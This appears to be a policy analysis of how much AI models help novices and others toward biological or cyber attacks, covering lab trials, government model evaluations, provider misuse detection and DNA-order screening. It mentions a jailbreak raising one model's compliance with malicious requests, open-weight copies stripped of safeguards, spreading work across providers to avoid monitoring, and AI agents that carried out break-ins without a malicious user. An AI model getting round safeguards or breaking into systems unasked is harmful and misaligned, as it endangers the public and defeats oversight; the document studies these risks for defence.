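Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, ran a longer study in 2025. (The first author is Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, not the James Zhang who surveyed developers' safety policies.) The title's "LLM" stands for large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer. The study used eight sets of biology tasks and two groups of novices:

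- Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. Each alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet.
- Forty-seven people with a science or engineering background and programming experience took on coding and design tasks, usually one each. They worked either with AI or without it.

Participants could use several models at once and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On the study's main measure, accuracy, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for participants with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, an increase of about three and a half times.

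| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | Not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not compared |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison doesn't show how experts with the same tools would score. The results on written questions also depend on ten people. AI made no clear difference on the long design task, but every participant had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the help a model could have given.

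The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so participants were failing to get, or to trust, the best available answers. Almost 90% of participants with AI did not mention any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of 2025 were not much of an obstacle, although some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and some had experience in testing language models.

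### The laboratory trial

The Active Site trial, whose main result surprised the forecasters, tested physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), with Righetti as one of the senior authors, describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders and advised on the design but didn't control it.

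The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions and had equipment and materials, but no instructions beyond a description of the goal. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

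| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not significant) |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (significant) |
| Typical task, estimated afterwards from all the tasks together | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The percentages for the core tasks represent four people with AI and five without. News reports saying AI gave novices no help overstate what such small numbers can show. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates it saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

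Participants with AI tended to do better on other measures. They succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the team monitored. The team estimated the 1.42-fold improvement only after seeing how few people had finished. Its interval includes no effect, but a modest benefit fits the data better than none.

In the ten-step example above, the same uncertainty becomes enormous. If AI multiplied a weak actor's 0.2 chance of success at each step by 1.42, the weak actors' expected successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.34, still well below the strong actors' 3.5. At the top of the interval, 2.62, they would be about 156, and at the bottom about 0.0005. So this trial, the largest of its kind, is compatible with either group dominating the risk. Real steps aren't all alike and the true baseline isn't 0.2, but more realistic numbers wouldn't solve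 the problem, because small uncertainties at each step multiply.

The results for individual tasks are more informative than the average. AI helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the control group managed without it. AI users did no better than the control group at only one monitored stage, completing the DNA assembly, which was one of the two tasks that stopped most people. As Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts, help with the easier steps does little for someone who can't complete the hardest one.

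### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A few months later, novices using o3 and similar models did little better in a laboratory than novices using search engines. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small difference.

Experts write the test questions and include the relevant details and correct terms. A novice at a bench doesn't know which details matter, and often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photograph seems an obvious way to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that using them more would have helped.

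Another explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if watching someone do the work teaches more than reading about it. Yet growing cells was supposed to be the task that depended most on tacit knowledge, and participants did much better at it than the team expected, even without AI.

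The models were also often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reached a similar view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after SecureBio and the research organization RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. The conversations contained frequent incorrect advice, including wrong choices of materials and method, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The 2026 models they compared gave more accurate advice.

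These explanations lead to different forecasts. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot won't change much, but if they failed because of bad advice, the 2025 result is already out of date. The evidence points at least partly to bad advice, since novices did well at the task that needed manual skill and badly at one where the models gave them wrong information. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* and warn against relying on laboratory inexperience as a security strategy. That warning seems right, but better advice doesn't guarantee that a novice can finish an experiment. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the size of the change is a guess.

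The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, as an attacker would have to. Even their low completion rate therefore probably overstates what a novice could do alone, with or without AI. But an attacker might keep going for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### People with some training

Trials with novices provide little evidence about people who already know some biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge.

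There is little direct evidence. Hong and colleagues mention demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers, and think differences in expertise may explain why their own participants gained less. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, ran an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed improvements to a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of testing. The experiment shows that a model can contribute to real laboratory work when competent people carry out its suggestions, but it doesn't measure how much GPT-5 helps experts, because no group of biologists worked without the model. In the Active Site trial, people with more biology experience didn't benefit noticeably more from AI, but almost all participants were beginners, and the team could check this only for growing cells.

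A small benefit to this middle group could matter more than a large one to novices. In the earlier example of 1,000 competent people among 99,000 others, raising the competent people's chance of passing each step from 0.7 to 0.8 adds about 79 expected successes. Doubling everyone else's chance adds about 8. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference isn't specific to them. A little help is more likely to get people through every step if they can already pass most of them.

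Both ways of assessing the danger would miss such people. They have no weapons program for an intelligence agency to find, and a test with undergraduates would not show what they could do with a model's help. Some developers' thresholds mention experts, but testers have mostly asked experts for their opinion of a model instead of measuring what they can do with it. A randomized trial with trained biologists would be more useful than another small one with beginners.

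### Results that would settle the point

The most useful trial would give the same tasks to people at several levels of training, with and without current AI models. That would trace the S-shaped curve in Sandberg and Nelson's model and show where AI moves it. Participants would have to carry one project from beginning to end, and researchers would have to report both the average result and the results of the best few.

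The trial would also have to be bigger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in 2025, it would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Including groups with several levels of training would make it very expensive, though easier tasks or a longer trial would raise the success rate and reduce the number of people needed.

| Result | What it would suggest |
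| --- | --- |
| Novices with AI finish the whole project several times as often, including the hardest task | Weak actors could dominate, and a list of programs would miss most of the risk |
| Novices improve at the easy tasks but still fail at the hardest | Stronger actors still dominate, and a list covers much of the risk |
| Graduates and experts from neighbouring fields improve much more than novices | The danger grows most among people whom neither a list nor a novice threshold covers |
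| Nobody improves much, even with 2026 models | AI changes little about who is dangerous, at least in laboratory work |

A model's failure at the hardest task would count for less than a clear success by novices using AI. A model released six months later might solve that task, but the novices' success would still stand. An assessor should therefore be quicker to act on a worrying trial than to relax after a reassuring one.

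Even a very good trial couldn't measure how many people want to attack, and no one could ethically test the step that Montague considers decisive. If a trial showed that weak actors had become able to produce a known virus, specialists could still disagree about whether any of them could cause a global catastrophe.

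## What assessors can observe about developers, account holders and people running open weights

To find out how many people want to attack and who they are, assessors have to watch the people who build and use AI models. Only a few developers build the leading models, and they publish a lot about themselves. Account holders on hosted models leave records with the provider. People who run open-weight models on their own machines leave almost no data that anyone collects.

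| | Developers | Account holders | People running open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Few, and known by name | Hundreds of millions | Unknown |
| Visible | Chips, data centers, releases, test scores | Requests, answers, payments, login times | Download counts, modified copies that people choose to publish |
| Who can see it | Anyone, though intelligence agencies see more | The provider | Hosting sites and researchers |
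| Hidden | Unreleased models | Who is behind an account, and why | Nearly all use |

### Chips, releases and test scores

An analyst can assess an AI developer much as earlier analysts assessed a nuclear program, by identifying the input that limits it and counting how much of it the developer has. For AI, that input is mostly computing capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI, reportedly delayed its releases in 2026 because it had less access to advanced chips. Data centers elsewhere in Asia had rented capacity to Chinese companies until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules. An analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have underestimated what these companies could train. Counting may get harder, because another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, is trying to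 move to Huawei's chips, which don't appear in American export records.

AI analysts have a big advantage over weapons analysts because they can test the product. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, for example. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the administration's AI Action Plan directs the center to evaluate leading Chinese models. The center also has to assess how capable adversaries' AI systems are, how widely people use foreign ones, and whether those systems have security flaws or spread foreign influence.

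| Model | Developer | Evaluated | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | About eight months behind the leading models |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
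| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Well behind leading US models on cyber tasks, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

Some of these findings are about a single model and others are about China. In the first evaluation, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI concluded more broadly from its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that a growing number of Chinese companies could build models at the open-weight frontier, which is similar to a finding about a weapons industry in a country estimate.

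Outside tests are useful because an AI company usually wants to look as capable as possible, whereas a government may hide a weapons program. For example, DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, and some of them were unpublished. On a widely used set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%, but on an unpublished software test V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

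To combine such results, CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. The chance that model i solves task j is

P = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. Every additional 200 points on the resulting scale roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

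Kimi K3 is a more worrying case. Moonshot AI offered the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once given initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real targets would usually be harder.

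The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, but Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare what the models can do rather than how much help an attacker can easily get from them. An attacker who can't get past the safeguards on a more capable US model might get more help from Kimi K3.

The ranking also depends on the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November 2026 an Israeli security firm found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI at finding flaws in web applications. The top model found 93% of the flaws and the best closed model found 86%, but each test application contained only 14 flaws, so the scores amount to 13 flaws against 12. The firm didn't test any of Anthropic's models. This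 result doesn't overturn CAISI's, but it suggests that the average lag of eight months may not apply to every hazard.

The speed of an assessment also matters. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI published the weights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Department of Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the think tank's report. Even 72 hours would be too late to prevent downloads, but defenders would get an earlier warning.

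Assessors can't tell from tests of released models what a developer is keeping back. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that Chinese models have consistently scored behind American ones in evaluations, yet many people in the United States still worry about a secret Chinese advantage. An unreleased model could be better than anything on the market, but analysts who treat every reassuring test as a sign of concealment would repeat the mistake intelligence agencies made over Iraq. It would be more useful to work out what a secret lead would require, such as chips and electricity, and look for those.

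Even a perfect evaluation of DeepSeek or Moonshot AI would show only what their models can do, so assessors have to look at a model's users for signs of who is misusing it.

### How providers turn accounts into actors

The provider of a hosted model can monitor users' requests, the model's internal computations and its answers, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. The provider usually also has payment details, network addresses and login times. Investigators typically start from one suspicious account and look for others that resemble it, such as accounts that use the same payment card, are active at the same hours, or send nearly identical requests. They treat these accounts as a cluster, a set of accounts that the same people probably control.

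Investigators can be confident that one team ran 20 accounts without knowing who the team is. To attribute the accounts to a state, they need further evidence, such as computer addresses that an earlier operation used, or targets that would interest only one government. A provider's threat report may therefore contain two judgments of very different strength, one about which accounts belong together and one about who controls them. Readers need the grounds for each, but Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 left out the grounds for naming China.

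The published cases often read like conventional intelligence reports. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) describes two from a report that Anthropic released in September 2026. In one, the Iranian government used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships. In the other, an operation with links to China used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies. A lone criminal would have little use for either project, so the aims are evidence that a state was involved. Investigators would get no such evidence from the aims of a person who wanted to kill indiscriminately.

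This method finds organizations more easily than individuals, because teams reuse accounts, software and habits. A novice who asks a few dozen questions from one account over several months forms no cluster. Threat reports will therefore tend to overstate the share of misuse that comes from states and organized groups. The absence of would-be bioterrorists from these reports is only weak evidence that none are using the models.

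Each provider also sees only the part of a project that uses its own systems. Frudd mentions people affiliated with the Chinese government who used Claude together with Chinese AI systems, and Anthropic would not have had logs from the Chinese systems. A user who splits a harmful project among three companies might look harmless to each of them.

### 120 attackers among 1.2 million false flags

Suppose 1.2 billion people use hosted models, and one in ten million of them, or 120 people, wants to use a model to cause mass harm. Suppose also that providers have a detector that catches all 120 and wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand. It would still flag about 1.2 million harmless users, so only about one in 10,000 flagged users would want to cause mass harm.

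This is the base-rate problem. The detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users, but there are so many of them that the harmless users it flags greatly outnumber the harmful ones. Providers couldn't reasonably ban everyone flagged, and reviewing the cases at ten minutes each would take about 100 people a full year.

A second signal helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first signal's. The first detector judged single messages, so the second signal might be based on a user's requests over several months. The table assumes that the second signal catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags one harmless user in 1,000. It also assumes that human reviewers then catch 90% of the remaining real cases and wrongly suspect one harmless user in 20.

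| After | Real cases left | Harmless users left | Share of cases that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First detector | 120 | 1,200,000 | 0.01% |
| Second signal | 108 | 1,200 | 8% |
| Human review | 97 | 60 | 62% |

Reviewers now have about 1,300 cases instead of 1.2 million. They could spend an hour on each and finish in less than one working year. An hour is enough time to read a whole conversation or check whether an account belongs to a university laboratory. But 23 of the 120 attackers have gone undetected.

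In practice, the two signals would be correlated. A virologist and a person planning an attack may both ask about dangerous viruses for months, so a harmless specialist who triggers the first signal is much more likely than other harmless users to trigger the second. Suppose 12,000 of the 1.2 million harmless users are such specialists and half of them also trigger the second signal. The second stage would then leave about 7,200 harmless users instead of 1,200, and the share of real cases among flagged users would fall from 8% to 1.5%. Vetting known specialists in advance would remove many of these false flags.

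The rate of one in ten million is invented, and providers would struggle to measure the true rate. They would need to check about 30 million accounts at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one such user. They can count the cases that reviewers confirm, which gives a rough minimum. If the detector stays the same, a sharp rise in that count would be a warning. The count would also be evidence about the intent rates that Righetti had to guess, though many people who ask a model about a weapon will never try to make one.

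### Open weights and their proxies

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, there are no logs for a detector to search, only download counts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at over three million a month. The number of users is hard to infer from this figure, because one engineer may download the same model many times and a single copy may serve thousands of customers.

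The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that American companies already use Chinese models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track". Attackers also have a reason to hide which model they run, which most of these companies presumably lack.

Someone who runs open weights at home leaves no log. But the largest models need expensive computers, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can keep logs like any other provider. Tse and colleagues consider these companies and the sites that distribute models the main remaining places to check customers and monitor use. The logs would be scattered among many firms, some with little interest in checking them.

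Developers can't directly observe how people use open weights, so Tse and colleagues suggest using proxies, such as the modified copies that people publish. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers can record how soon such a copy appears after a release and how often people download it. They can sometimes identify the original model a copy came from, or find a hidden mark that the developer placed in the weights.

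A count of modified copies may help an assessor judge how easily a novice could get an unrestricted model, but it is a poor guide to how many people want one for an attack. Many people remove safeguards because they find refusals annoying, and a serious attacker who alters a model has no reason to publish the altered version. People can also remove the hidden marks with some effort.

Another proxy is misuse of comparable hosted models. If providers see users trying to get a certain kind of help, people running open weights are probably trying to get it too. But the two groups differ in an important way, because someone who expects a provider to notice misuse has a reason to choose an open model. Suppose a provider bans 100 malicious users and 60 of them switch to open weights. The provider would see a large fall in misuse in its logs, even though more than half of that misuse had moved to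 models it can't monitor.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

A developer can learn something about its users before it publishes a model's weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when it released the model first to vetted partners, then as a hosted service, and published the weights after it had finished its safety evaluations.

Z.AI could know much less about its users at each successive stage of the release. It knew its partners by name. It could log what customers of the hosted service did and close their accounts, though it might not know who they were. After it published the weights, anyone could use the model without Z.AI knowing. Casper and colleagues favour staged releases partly because a developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

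However, an attacker who expects the weights to be published in a few weeks can wait for them. Staging is therefore better at revealing careless misuse and unexpected abilities than at finding patient attackers, and a period without incidents on the hosted service wouldn't be good evidence that the weights were safe to publish. Staging does give outside assessors time to test the model. Kimi K3's weights were planned for release only 11 days after the hosted service, but that was long enough for the British and American institutes to publish their first results.

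### Warning from purchases, DNA orders and incidents

If assessors can't see people using a model, they might still see what those people do next. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, looked for such warning signs in a study for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024) proposed nine indicators. Seven are advances in technology or easier access to it, such as the spread of benchtop machines that make DNA, chatbots connected to biological design tools, and laboratories that customers control remotely. The other two concern states; one is that a state already able to make biological weapons becomes a leader in AI.

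The nine indicators can help show when assessors should revise their estimates of how many people are capable of an attack. This is useful because LaLonde and colleagues thought in early 2024 that AI was highly unlikely to give an unskilled person dramatic new capabilities, and recommended repeating their analysis at least once a year. But none of the nine would reveal a particular person preparing an attack, and an intelligence service would normally also want indicators that change when somebody starts to act.

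Orders for synthetic DNA come closest to such an indicator. LaLonde and colleagues say it is important to monitor the point where someone takes information from a computer into a laboratory. Members of an industry consortium, the IGSC, voluntarily compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and follow up any match. Many suppliers also check their customers. This screening works equally well for hosted and open models because suppliers don't need to know which AI model, if any, a customer used.

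The base rate is also much higher among DNA customers. Suppose that ten of the 120 malicious users in the earlier example get as far as ordering DNA, from suppliers with a total of 100,000 customers. A check that catches all ten and wrongly flags one customer in a thousand would produce about 100 false flags, so one flag in 11 would be real, compared with one in 10,000 for the first detector. These numbers are invented too, but far fewer people order DNA than talk to a chatbot, and ordering DNA is closer to an attack than asking a question is.

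Screening still has gaps. Some suppliers don't take part, people with a benchtop machine may not need to order from a supplier, and comparison with known sequences works less well for new ones. The biologists David Baker and George Church have proposed keeping encrypted records of all synthesis, which investigators could search only in an emergency. The records would help them trace an attack, much as investigators of the anthrax letters worked backwards from the material, and might deter some people. But they would give little warning, because nobody would look at them until something had gone wrong. LaLonde and colleagues add that the system would take significant investment.

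A cyberattack requires no comparable purchase, so assessors rely more on incident reports. Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to notice trends, such as small criminal groups carrying out operations that used to require a skilled team. But victims seldom know whether an attacker used a model, or which one, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computer. Incident reports are much less useful as a warning of biological attacks, because the first attack could be catastrophic.

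The AI agents that carried out the 2026 break-ins belonged to known developers, and no malicious user was involved. Assessors could therefore ask those developers for records and an explanation, which they can't do when an unknown person misuses a downloaded model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the US government gave its intelligence chief a formal role in assessing AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead a new Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, alongside leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the force's job as coordinating the federal response rather than regulating companies.

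The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the force's charter includes a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. This review could help find unidentified attackers more than anything else the force does, because incident reports are one of the few sources that don't depend on a provider's logs.

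Clayton's public comments have mostly been about states. After the force's first meeting, in mid-October, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical capability and warned companies about espionage. American intelligence agencies have the most experience with state adversaries, so the force may also concentrate on them.

On the other hand, an intelligence chief could help create the data-sharing partnership that Hersman and Nelson want. But most people a detector flags are harmless, and many would be Americans. In the base-rate example, if providers shared only the cases left after human review, intelligence agencies would receive data on 157 people, 60 of them harmless. If providers shared every flag from the first detector, the agencies would receive data on 1.2 million harmless people.
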